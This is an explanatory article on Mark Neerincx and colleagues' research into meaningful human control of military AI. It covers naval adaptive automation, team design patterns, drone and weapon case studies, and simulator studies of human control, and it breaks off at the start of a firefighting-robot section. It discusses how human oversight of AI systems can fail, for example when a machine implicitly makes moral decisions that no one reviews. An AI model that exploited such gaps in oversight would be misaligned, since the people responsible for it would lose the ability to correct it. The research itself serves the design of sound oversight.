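# Mark Neerincx on meaningful human control of AI in military settings

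## Neerincx's work and what he and his colleagues mean by control

Mark Neerincx is a principal scientist at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, and professor of human-centered computing at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He studies how people and artificial intelligence (AI) can work together and learn from each other over time. His TNO staff page, *Mark Neerincx*, describes the aim as lifelong co-learning between people and AI "agents", which requires AI that can reason about its own reasoning and adapt to the needs of a person or group. The page mentions defence teams alongside healthcare and security teams, and the first publication it lists is about a robot that helps children manage their diabetes.

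In defence, Neerincx and his colleagues work on meaningful human control, the idea that people, not machines, should make the morally important decisions when armed forces use AI. The idea grew out of the dispute over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Campaigners and many governments agree that people should keep control of such weapons, but they have argued for more than a decade about what control requires. Neerincx and his colleagues approach that question as engineers. They want to know which decisions are moral ones, who can make them, and how to check that those people are in control.

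### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The group was responding to inconsistencies in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and had argued that this could be entirely legal.

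Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that the minister's promise meant little without a definition. A person always sets some parameters of a mission, so setting parameters cannot be enough on its own. The group asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for what happens.

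The phrase soon reached the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Article 36 wrote briefing papers for delegates to the November 2013 and May 2014 meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many states at the second meeting welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion. But people began to drop the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR warned that the phrase could now refer to control over attacks, over whole weapon systems or over their critical functions. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, while others thought that good design and predictable behaviour would suffice without anyone approving each attack.

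Two philosophers at TU Delft tried to supply the missing theory. Neerincx had no part in their paper. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the observation that a person "in the loop" may control nothing of importance. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has a causal role in the attack and no real say in it. Drawing on philosophical work about free will and responsibility, they propose two necessary conditions:

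- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the tracing condition requires a person who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Kozlovski's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Identifying the safety driver afterwards would not satisfy the condition. Uber would have needed a responsible person with suitable training, in a system that made it technically feasible for that person to act.

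Kozlovski, who also works at TU Delft, sees a gap in the theory too. Tracking assumes that a system can weigh the relevant reasons and act on the result, but sometimes the reasons do not support one best action. A system that tracked them faithfully could still not determine what to do. This is awkward for military use, where the values in conflict are often the lives of different groups of people.

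### From naval workload to ethical values

Neerincx came to the subject through a more practical problem, the workload of naval officers. In the command centre of a warship, a small team follows every ship and aircraft in the area. The combat management system represents each one as a "track", and the team works out what it is, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, and whether to use force against it. In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) saw two dangers as fewer people handle more information. Officers may be overwhelmed by information at busy moments, and in quiet periods they may fail to build up situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

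Adaptive automation is meant to deal with both. The machine takes over work when a person is overloaded and gives it back when things calm down. de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, a chapter that Neerincx did not co-write, explain how this works. The officer and the machine each keep their own picture of the situation, and the machine's share of the work depends on the level of automation:

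| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Advice | Makes its own view available when the officer asks |
| Consent | Alerts the officer when the two pictures differ |
| Veto | Acts for itself, but tells the officer, who can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task entirely |

Knowing when to shift work is the hard part. De Greef and Arciszewski treat a growing number of differences between the two pictures and slower reactions to alerts as signs that an officer is falling behind. They combine these signs with a model of cognitive task load that Neerincx published in 2003. The model estimates mental burden from the share of time a person is occupied (which should stay below 70 to 80 per cent), the difficulty of the thinking involved, and the number of switches between tasks. De Greef and Arciszewski tested the idea on eighteen students. Across three scenarios, they raised the number of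 tracks from 9 to 19 to 34, and the number showing hostile behaviour from 1 to 7 to 16. The students reported a significantly higher workload at each step.

Neerincx co-authored *Adaptive automation based on an object-oriented task model* (de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010), which reports a test of the system with eight naval officers in a realistic simulated command centre. De Greef and Arciszewski appear to describe the same experiment, with four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. After a day of instruction and practice, the participants worked through scenarios of about twenty minutes each. Some involved fairly traditional air and surface warfare, and in others the mission was to stop smugglers while a terrorist attack was also possible. The researchers compared performance with and without the adaptive mode.

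*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an overall efficiency gain of 60 per cent, and 65 per cent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios. The researchers found no negative side effects. De Greef and Arciszewski add that the participants' trust and their own ratings of workload did not differ between the two modes, which is a little odd for a system meant to relieve overload. The gain is large, but a simulator test with eight people could easily miss a rare and serious error. It also measured how efficiently officers worked, not whether they would notice the machine wrongly labelling a civilian ship as hostile.

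The naval research did limit the machine's authority. In the 2009 design by Arciszewski and colleagues, users make "working agreements" that fix in advance how much the machine may take over. Neerincx did not co-author their article, but the idea returns in his later work as "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises.

Soon afterwards, Neerincx helped bring ethics into situated cognitive engineering, a method he had co-founded. Designers who use it study the users and their setting, write down requirements with the reasons for each, test them with users and revise. The method had no explicit place for ethical values, and he co-wrote two short papers on this problem, *Ethical values in situated cognitive engineering* (de Greef, Neerincx and colleagues, 2012) and *sCEthics* (de Greef, Mohabir and colleagues, 2013). Van den Hoven, a co-author of the first, later helped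 to formulate tracking and tracing.

Mohabir's master's thesis, *Adding Ethical Values to Situated Cognitive Engineering* (2013), which had Neerincx on its committee, describes the combined method in detail. It adds value-sensitive design, a method for identifying the values of people affected by a technology and the conflicts between those values. Mohabir says that value-sensitive design lacks a systematic way to turn values into requirements, and that writing requirements is the strength of situated cognitive engineering. Designers using the combined method start with a value such as privacy, look for the norms or policies that express it, and derive requirements from those. Anyone who later questions a requirement can trace it back to the value behind it. Mohabir motivates the work with the case of a highly autonomous drone that decides to bomb a building that might contain terrorists,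 and asks who would be responsible.

Eleven participants tried six additions to the software that supports the method. They found five useful, though several needed changes to reduce the work involved, and judged the sixth, an extended system for writing scenarios, not worth the effort. These findings are opinions about a design tool, and nobody built a drone with it to test whether the drone was more ethical.

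Mohabir also presented the method in The Hague in July 2012, at the first meeting of a research project on military technology and responsibility. The audience of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about whether designers can rank values by importance, and debated whether designers should consider insurgents' interests. Kozlovski raised a similar argument about ranking thirteen years later. The meeting's organisers, de Greef and Leveringhaus, later wrote *An ethical boundary agent to prevent the abdication of responsibility* (2013), about responsibility in combat systems, without Neerincx.

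### The definition in the 2023 chapter

Neerincx and three TNO colleagues, Jurriaan van Diggelen, Karel van den Bosch and Marc Steen, later gave their own joint definition. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen et al., 2023), they write that under meaningful human control people are enabled to make all moral decisions and machines make none. The definition depends on what "moral decision", "enabled" and "make" mean.

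The authors define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values. Physical integrity is the obvious one in war, but they also mention privacy, freedom, safety and comradeship. The effect may be direct or occur further down the chain of command. Decisions to hold back or to delegate also count. There is therefore no single moral decision maker. The chapter cites an analysis that divides the use of force into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack, and people make moral decisions throughout.

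The authors borrow a case from Afghanistan to show how hard such decisions can be. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether civilians are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. The laws of war require them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military aim. The authors think these principles offer little guidance here.

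Enabling someone to decide means giving them the right conditions, including enough time, information and situation awareness. The chapter's counterexample is a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation on the motorway. The driver is formally in charge but was never in a position to act, and gets the blame for a bad design. So a navy could not meet the definition just by putting an officer in front of a screen with an "approve" button.

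The third term separates making a decision from carrying it out. A machine may carry out a moral decision a person has already made. Without this allowance, the definition would rule out many existing weapons and be hard to reconcile with armed forces' reasons for wanting autonomy. The enemy may jam the radio link to a robot, an incoming missile may be too fast for a human operator, or there may be too many robots for people to steer one by one.

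This is stricter than the philosophers' account in one respect, because van Diggelen and colleagues start from a division of labour in which machines make no moral decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a highly autonomous system can still be under human control, provided that it responds to the right human reasons and someone remains responsible.

### The torpedo, the mine and the unmanned vessel

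The chapter applies the distinction to three weapons. The first, a guided torpedo, seems a fairly clear case, because a person chooses the target before launch and the torpedo only carries out that choice.

The second is a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship. The person has chosen a description of the target, but chance determines which ship passes, when it passes and what else is nearby. The person has still made a decision, but with much less knowledge of its consequences. One way to reduce this uncertainty is to limit how long the weapon stays active, which UNIDIR notes a 1907 Hague convention already does for unanchored mines.

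The third is an unmanned vessel instructed to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat. "Threat" is a much looser description than a sound pattern, since it involves a judgement about what someone intends to do. In the earlier naval research, de Greef and Arciszewski list speed, manoeuvring and adherence to a sea lane among the clues to a track's identity, and note that even tracks labelled hostile do not necessarily attack.

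van Diggelen and colleagues do not say on which side of the line the mine and the vessel fall. They describe a spectrum, concede that the boundary "is not clearly definable", and leave it to expert judgement whether the machine has any real freedom in interpreting its commands.

They could probably not have avoided this. By their definition, delegating is itself a moral decision, so a commander who launches the vessel could claim to have made the decision already and describe everything the vessel does next as carrying it out. They rule out this claim by excluding any autonomous behaviour that influences the decision's outcome. Taken literally, though, that would also exclude the torpedo, because its steering affects whether it hits. Someone therefore has to judge how much interpretation by the machine is too much. For the vessel, the answer probably depends on how "threat" is programmed.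 If it means a fast object heading straight for the ship in an empty sea, the vessel is not very different from the mine. If a trained classifier determines what a threat looks like, much of the order's meaning comes from the machine.

Leaving this to experts is reasonable engineering practice but a weak safeguard on its own. The chapter gives them no test to apply, and experts employed by a navy that wants the vessel may be inclined to conclude that the navy's officers have already made the decision.

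The chapter's broad definition of a moral decision makes the problem more common. Article 36 was concerned with attacks, but this definition also covers systems that never fire a shot, such as software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, because people further down the chain may use force based on its labels. This seems right, since a wrong label can lead to a death just as a wrong shot can. But the authors say that almost every AI system in defence poses moral challenges, which makes a rule that machines may make no moral decisions extremely demanding.

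Neerincx's earlier research shows how demanding the 2023 definition is. At the naval system's higher levels of automation, the machine can take over some of the command team's work on certain tracks, and that work includes identifying a track as friendly or hostile. Under the definition, a machine that makes this identification seems to be making a moral decision. The best defence would be that the officers already made the decision when they agreed what the machine could take over. That defence is plausible for a narrow agreement about, say, airliners on a published route, but much less plausible for a general permission to identify any track that appears.

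## Dividing moral decisions between people and machines

Designers can reserve moral decisions for people only if they know where those decisions will come up. In the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues therefore examine the technology, the military context and the points where values conflict before dividing the work between people and machines.

### Finding the decisions

The type of AI matters because some systems are much easier to predict than others. The paper uses a NATO classification with three types. Systems that follow instructions people wrote, such as guided torpedoes and planning software, usually behave consistently. Systems that learn from past data can handle cases that were not in that data, and people control them partly by choosing the training examples. Systems that model their social surroundings and adapt during use, such as some highly autonomous aircraft, are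 the hardest to predict and control.

The authors leave out artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most tasks. They expect it to create unprecedented control problems, but in 2023 they thought it unclear whether, when or in what form it would appear. The choice already looks dated. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on dilemmas about military targets, and models that can be used on almost any subject are hard to fit into a scheme of torpedoes and self-driving vehicles.

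Next, the designers study the mission with people who know the work. They ask who makes moral decisions and when, what those people need to know, what information they have and how much time pressure they face. They write scenarios for missions that go to plan and "what-if" scenarios for problems that could arise, such as opponents hiding weapons in hospitals, using civilians as shields or spreading manipulated videos of soldiers behaving badly.

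The designers then list the values at stake and look in each scenario for moments when protecting one value means sacrificing another. Using a robot to inspect a house for signs of terrorism, for example, sacrifices the residents' privacy for the community's safety. Under the chapter's definition of control, a person has to make that choice. The authors want soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to do this analysis together, immersed enough in the scenario to appreciate the conflict.

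This is sensible, but it finds only the conflicts that the participants can imagine, and an enemy has good reason to create others. A design therefore also has to allow for unplanned decisions.

### Deciding early and deciding late

People exercise prior control in advance, as in the naval working agreements, and real-time control when a moral problem arises or shortly before. A planner who forbids a drone to fly low over a village has time to think and consult others, but does not know who will be in the village that day. An operator who takes over steering can see who is there if the drone sends enough information, but may have only seconds to decide.

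Van Diggelen and colleagues would move as many moral decisions as possible into the planning phase and keep realtime control for last-minute changes. Military command already works like this. A commander makes a plan, a briefing officer makes it more specific, and the soldiers adjust it to what they find.

### The team design patterns

The authors describe who does what and when using team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how a team divides its tasks and how that division changes. In *Meaningful Human Control*, a NATO seminar talk he gave without Neerincx, van Diggelen (2019) set the goal of building a library of such patterns. Each entry covers when to use a pattern and its good and bad effects. For instance, steering a drone by remote control gives a clear single point of control but a heavy workload.

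Neerincx was one of the five authors who applied the idea to moral decisions the following year. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, break a moral decision into several jobs. Someone must notice that a situation is morally sensitive, someone must decide, and someone may have to explain the situation to whoever decides. They describe four ways to share these jobs:

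| Pattern | The person | The machine | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | Watches everything and takes over when a moral problem appears | Does the routine work | The person has too much to watch, or so little that attention drifts |
| Supported | Watches only for moral problems and takes over | Also explains the situation when interrupted | The explanation biases the decision |
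| Coactive | Does other work until called | Spots the problem, hands over and helps to decide | The handover takes too long |
| Autonomous | States their values in advance | Spots problems and decides alone | Nobody manages to capture the values adequately |

The authors thought the autonomous pattern was impossible with 2020 technology. They also conceded that, in the pattern that gives people the most to do, if an overloaded or drowsy operator misses a moral problem, the machine carries on and implicitly makes the decision. They offered all four patterns as illustrations and left testing them for later.

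The 2023 chapter has ten patterns (TDP1 to TDP10). The four simplest are building blocks: a machine does a non-moral task (TDP1), a person does a moral task (TDP2), they do a moral task together (TDP3), or a person checks that the machine stays away from moral tasks (TDP4). The rest mostly arrange such blocks in time. In the diagrams, people have hearts, which stand for emotion and intuition, and ordinary machines do not. A machine with a computational model of morality has an angular heart, because its morality may be only a shallow simulation.

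### The drone and the civilians

The chapter's main example is a drone that surveys an area by itself at low altitude, as the operation plan prescribes. When civilians appear, flying higher would invade their privacy less but make the inspection less thorough.

Under TDP5, a person watches the drone and takes over when they see the civilians. They then weigh the inspection against privacy and set the altitude, using the best information available at that moment. But the pattern depends on someone watching, perhaps for hours, for something that rarely happens. Van Diggelen and colleagues object that this kind of supervision gives people the dull job of acting as a failsafe. Giving the operator more drones to watch relieves the boredom but makes each one harder to follow. If the operator misses the civilians, the drone stays low without anyone having decided that it should.

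In TDP6, a person makes the decision before take-off by forbidding the drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone obeys. (In TDP7, several people set the rules.) Nobody has to keep watch, but the rule may turn out to be wrong for the situation, for example if the civilians are injured and a low pass would help rescuers find them. The authors treat the machine's part of this pattern as morally neutral, which seems too generous in a war where fighters do not wear uniforms, because the drone has to decide who is a civilian.

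TDP8 adds a last-moment human decision to the rule. For example, the drone might climb by default while an operator looks at the actual scene and confirms or changes the altitude. Of the patterns, TDP8 comes closest to the authors' advice to combine prior and realtime control. It needs a working radio link and an operator who does more than approve whatever the rule produces. The authors also suggest that it may protect drone pilots from the emotional harm of killing at long range, but they give no evidence for this, and having to make the final decision could just as easily add to the harm.

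With TDP10, the machine watches for morally sensitive situations and, when it detects one, calls a person to set the altitude. This spares the operator the tedium of watching, but the operator cannot correct a problem that the machine never reports. Since not acting can also be a moral decision, a machine that judges a scene not worth reporting comes close to making one.

In TDP9 the drone is an artificial moral agent, a machine that uses its model of morality to make moral decisions. It chooses the altitude during the flight without following a planner's rule or calling an operator. If it weighs privacy wrongly, nobody can notice until afterwards.

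### What the person has to know

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, consider what people must know for each kind of control to be meaningful. Neerincx did not co-write this paper, which comes from a 2024 conference. It proposes five patterns:

- **Realtime control** requires one operator with good situation awareness, including awareness of what is morally at stake.
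- **Distributed realtime control** requires a group that has the full picture between them, like the pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and intelligence analyst behind a Reaper drone.
- **Prior control** requires "anticipatory awareness", the ability to imagine the morally important situations that could arise.
- **Goal-based control**, in which the person sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions, also requires an understanding of how the machine will pursue that goal.
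- **Human-machine teaming** requires justified trust that the machine will do the right things and coordinate with people when necessary.

Another drone example shows how prior control can fail. Someone at a base programs a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, on a route that avoids sacred buildings. That person has meaningful control if the village is as they imagined, but may lose it if the drone meets a funeral procession that nobody foresaw, even though the drone follows every instruction. At take-off, a commander can therefore only judge how likely a surprise is, and can't be sure that prior control will hold.

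The authors accept prior control for at least one real weapon, the Israeli Harpy. It circles for up to two hours, looking for a radar with a particular signature, and attacks if it finds one, without further human intervention. The operator has to foresee only what could happen in those two hours, and the weapon is not meant for cities. The authors reject prior control for the fictional drones in the film *Slaughterbots*, which hunt people by their faces. An operator would probably be unable to predict how the drones would treat bystanders, lookalikes and half-hidden faces, as prior control would require.

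The AIV and CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law, seem stricter about prior control. Their report *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022) uses a five-level scale of autonomy. At the highest level, a weapon selects and attacks targets using goals that people set during planning or activation, with no further human involvement. The two bodies hold that such a weapon is not under meaningful human control. The description seems to fit the Harpy, but they list the Harpy as only partially autonomous, a category they think people can control. The underlying disagreement may be over how detailed an instruction must be to count as control.

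In the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues proposed designing AI as a teammate to avoid the tedium of supervision. But in the 2024 work on patterns, he and his new co-authors judged that control through teaming was not yet feasible, because even the most sophisticated systems showed only elementary team behaviour.

### Goalkeeper and the moral operational design domain

Another way to limit surprises is to restrict where a machine may act alone. The 2023 chapter calls the permitted conditions a "moral operational design domain", in which a system, given its design, will operate in a morally acceptable way. The term comes from *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), a TU Delft paper that Neerincx did not co-write. Makers of automated cars already specify the conditions in which their software can drive. The Delft group also considers what a system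 ought to do, since a possible use, such as using a hammer as a weapon, is not necessarily acceptable.

The chapter's example is Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down missiles. The Dutch navy had 16, according to the defence publication Janes. Goalkeeper can fire autonomously, but navies use that mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

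Goalkeeper does this without any AI, as Schraagen (2024), another TNO researcher, points out in *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter Neerincx did not co-write. Operators switch it on, set limits on the speed and angle of approach of the objects it may attack, and can physically disable it. It will also destroy a friendly target that falls within those limits. The crew accepts that risk in advance because they could lose the ship if a person had to check each missile.

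Such limits are much harder to draw for the surveillance drone. A radar can measure speed and angle, but no sensor detects the presence of civilians as reliably. A commander can program the drone to stay out of a village but cannot stop the villagers from walking into the survey area. Van Diggelen and colleagues would allow armed ground robots on open battlefields and keep them out of cities, but that rule faces the same difficulty. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral boundaries will remain blurred, because people disagree about them and cannot quantify everything that matters. They want people, not machines, to decide when to depart from those boundaries.

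The 2023 authors say that no conditions would be acceptable for some dangerous and unpredictable systems. The domain for such a system is empty, which amounts to banning it.

### Who gets the blame

A badly divided task can also leave the wrong person responsible. The chapter takes up Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which Elish named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame while the technology's reputation is protected.

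One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft and did not recover. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other aircraft.

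Van Diggelen and colleagues use the idea mainly for people who have too little time or information. Elish thinks these pilots should have had enough time. But automation had left two of them with little practice flying by hand, and the alarms and controls made the situation harder to understand. A drone designer would not solve that problem just by guaranteeing the operator thirty seconds to take over.

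Responsibility can also spread so widely that nobody clearly bears it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. If the drone films civilians from too low, the causes might include the commander's order, the planner's rule, the engineer's training data and the operator's inattention. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that armed forces have dealt with this problem for centuries and must develop their methods further for AI, but they do not say how. TDP7 may make the problem worse by adding people. According to the 2024 paper, responsibility becomes harder to assign as the number of controllers grows, and indirect control makes it easier to evade.

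Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue more specifically that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. They also want organisations to log the human decisions behind a system so that investigators can trace its actions to particular people. A log would help with the problem of many hands, but it would not protect an operator in the moral crumple zone, because the operator's failure to act might be its clearest entry.

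### Can training on human values count as control?

Taken literally, the 2023 definition rules out the drone in TDP9, because a machine would be making a moral decision. However, van Diggelen and colleagues write that one might argue that people indirectly control the machine's decisions if all the values in its moral model came from people. For highly capable machines in complex settings, this may be the only feasible form of prior control. van der Waa and colleagues had already seen an advantage in being able to trace such a machine's decisions back to a controlled process in which someone stated their values.

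Much of the wider debate, in which Neerincx had no part, is about whether a machine can be moral at all. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* cites the philosopher Beavers, who counts anything that does the right thing as a moral agent, regardless of how it does so. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that a machine could behave just like a virtuous person without acting for the right reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models lack it. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) question the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents, including the claim that they would reason better than people.

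These arguments matter less for control than whether the people who supplied the machine's values could foresee what it would do with them. Goalkeeper's crew can control it even though it has no moral reasons, and a machine with excellent moral reasons could still be outside anyone's control.

The 2024 paper supports this test. It rejects the reply that an operator could trust the manufacturer and certifiers of a *Slaughterbots* drone to have built it morally, on the grounds that those people are too far from the incident and know too little about its context to have made the decision. The same objection applies to people who answered questions about their values long before a mission.

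Foresight is also difficult if the machine's values are inconsistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests whether models coherently rank seven moral principles that an attack might violate through collateral damage. A model that ranks A above B and B above C should also rank A above C. Most of the models' choices lacked the structure needed even to begin assessing their moral competence. Someone who delegates a decision to such a model cannot know which values it will put first.

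Training on human values may make a machine's decisions more acceptable, but on this evidence it does not make them human decisions. The case for calling them human would be stronger if the task were narrow and people had tested the machine until they could predict its choices. But a planner could probably write down the rule for such a predictable task and use TDP6.

Some researchers now prefer machines that advise. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a shift towards systems that identify a dilemma and help a person think it through, much as in TDP3 and TDP10. The person still makes the decision, but the 2020 warning about biased explanations still applies. An operator who knows about the civilians only from the machine's summary may choose the altitude that the summary makes look better.

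## Testing whether people are in control

A team design pattern shows who is supposed to make a moral decision, but designers still have to check whether that person is in control once the team is working. Van Diggelen and colleagues want them to check this in the laboratory, because "fail fast, fail often" is a poor rule when failures can kill people. They propose three measures:

| Measure | How researchers check it | What it can miss |
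|---|---|---|
| Experienced control | Ask people whether they felt in control | People may feel in control when they are not |
| Moral ability | Check whether they had enough expertise, time and situation awareness | Someone able to decide well may still approve whatever the machine suggests |
| Values evaluation | Ask afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate | The decisions may match their values by luck |

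Moral ability is close to NATO researchers' conditions for control. For someone who decides in advance, it includes predicting the situation accurately. Another weakness of the values evaluation is that it covers only the team's views. Villagers under a surveillance drone, for example, may also have views on how low it should fly.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

Neerincx and his colleagues tried their approach in a project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They imagined teams of three soldiers on foot and five dog-shaped robots, similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. The robots could navigate and recognise images on their own. They carried cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers but no weapons, because the ministry did not envisage arming them.

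The scenario takes place in Maresland, a fictional country with a violent separatist group. An explosion has hit a residential building, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims, while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second attack. Eight soldiers went through the mission in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill. The researchers were interested in situations where the robot was out of sight, searched a house, helped to decide which victims to treat first or lost its network connection.

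Some of the soldiers said that control was important but that they did not want to approve many of the robot's actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore added a requirement to limit communication and suggested prior control as one way to meet it. The soldiers also felt less in control when they did not know what an out-of-sight robot was doing, and found it hard to be sure that a robot in front of them was not hostile, so the team added requirements to keep soldiers aware of the robot's location and actions. These requirements partly conflict with the limit on communication, because a robot that keeps reporting its position communicates more.

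A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop and made a map of their values:

- For the mission, they named justice, peace, and the safety and health of both citizens and troops. One soldier remarked that troops who wanted to avoid all risk might as well have stayed at home.
- For the robot, they wanted effectiveness, accuracy, reliability and transparency. They thought it should only assist, partly because a camera 70 centimetres above the ground can miss victims that a standing person would see.
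- For working together, they named trust, knowledge, training and accountability. They saw trust as a condition for control, and expected it to grow slowly and disappear quickly.

The workshop produced three more requirements. Robots should stay near people, because an unarmed robot cannot arrest anyone and may reveal that soldiers are coming. They should not go on missions that require silence, which seems to exclude them from the covert half of the study's scenario. Robots should also be able to work out when and how to follow instructions prepared in advance, because missions rarely go to plan. This last requirement raises the same problem as the unmanned vessel, because the robot would have some freedom to interpret its orders.

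The study did well at revealing problems that designers had overlooked, and eight soldiers are enough for that. But it could not show whether any design gives soldiers control. The researchers had not yet chosen a team design pattern, so they had nothing to compare, and the chapter reports the soldiers' comments without any scores. In the workshop, the researchers asked the soldiers what they valued, but the chapter does not report whether the soldiers thought the team's decisions had respected those values.

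### Triage in a simulated pandemic

A TNO team that included van Diggelen and van den Bosch, but not Neerincx, had already begun to compare designs. They built a simulated hospital in which a person and a software agent decide whether patients go to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There are too few beds, and patients get worse while they wait. The person and the agent can work together in three ways:

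- With **decision support**, the agent provides statistics and advice, and the person decides.
- With **task allocation**, they divide the patients between them.
- With **supervised autonomy**, the agent makes every decision, partly on the basis of the person's earlier answers about their values. This is a form of prior control.

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues tested these designs with seven health professionals in November 2020. Four had done triage as volunteers and three worked in hospitals. They first worked alone and then used the three designs in the order above, so practice or tiredness could have affected their opinions. One did not try task allocation because of a technical fault. The researchers relied mainly on interviews.

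Five of the seven professionals ranked decision support first, mainly because they felt in complete control. But when the agent disagreed with them, many took this as a sign to change their decision. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", though the advice came from the choices of ten people who were not medical experts. The professionals therefore felt most in control under the design in which they were deferring to non-experts, which is a serious problem for any test that relies on how much control people feel they have.

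Task allocation was faster, but most participants struggled to keep an overview. The agent could fill the last intensive care bed while they were still thinking about another patient. Two felt less pressure because they relied on the agent's decisions.

Six of the seven professionals liked supervised autonomy least. They could not overrule the agent, and none felt that answering questions about their values had given them control, even when they thought the agent was following their answers. They also felt less responsible for the patients. This casts some doubt on the 2023 chapter's advice to move as many moral decisions as possible into the planning phase. However, the professionals had answered only four questions, about age, profession, gender and family situation. A commander who had spent days planning a mission might feel much more in control of it.

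The agent also explained its decisions, but the professionals rarely read the explanations because they felt too rushed. One said that reading an explanation meant missing the decisions about three other patients.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator for a more quantitative test in February 2021. Their 21 participants had no medical background. Each worked alone first and then used the three designs in random order, with 16 patients each time. The two studies had different participants and took place months apart, so they do not share data. But they are not fully independent, because all five researchers who wrote the later paper had also worked on the earlier one.

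The 2025 paper divides control into three parts. Subjective control is much like experienced control. Normative control concerns whether the team follows official guidelines, and moral control concerns whether it follows the person's own values.

How much control participants felt they had did not differ significantly between the designs, and neither did their satisfaction with the decisions. According to the abstract, participants could exercise more control when they received advice or shared the work, but their ratings of control do not show this. The moral burden they reported did differ, and it was lowest when the agent decided alone, which was also the design they liked least.

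To assess normative control, an experienced ambulance nurse judged which decisions complied with the guidelines. Overall, 54 per cent did. Compliance was highest under task allocation, followed by decision support. Under supervised autonomy, it was not significantly higher than when people worked alone. More simulated patients also survived under task allocation and decision support than under supervised autonomy.

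These results support keeping people involved, but compliance is an imperfect sign of control. The nurse judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were left, so a participant who saved a bed for someone sicker could break the guidelines and still make a good decision. Van den Bosch and colleagues also accept that a team may comply by coincidence. And since the agents had the guidelines built in, some of the compliance could come from their programming rather than from human control.

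The measure of moral control failed. The researchers asked participants whether factors such as age and marital status should affect who gets a bed, then checked whether the decisions matched their answers. The scores were close to zero under every design. The researchers think such direct questions did not make people reflect deeply enough.

The measure may have a further problem, because the scores were close to zero even when the agent decided alone, using a model built partly from those same answers. Patients' symptoms and the shortage of beds probably influenced the decisions far more than people's values did. If the measure cannot detect people's values in software programmed with them, it is unlikely to detect them in a team's behaviour. This also matters for artificial moral agents, because nobody can build people's values into a machine without a reliable way to learn what those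 values are.

### Scoring control over a firefighting robot

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a TU Delft doctoral thesis that Neerincx supervised, includes another method for scoring control and an experiment that uses it. Both concern firefighting. The Rotterdam fire brigade already uses remote-controlled robots in buildings that are too dangerous for people, and more autonomous robots could reduce the operators' workload.

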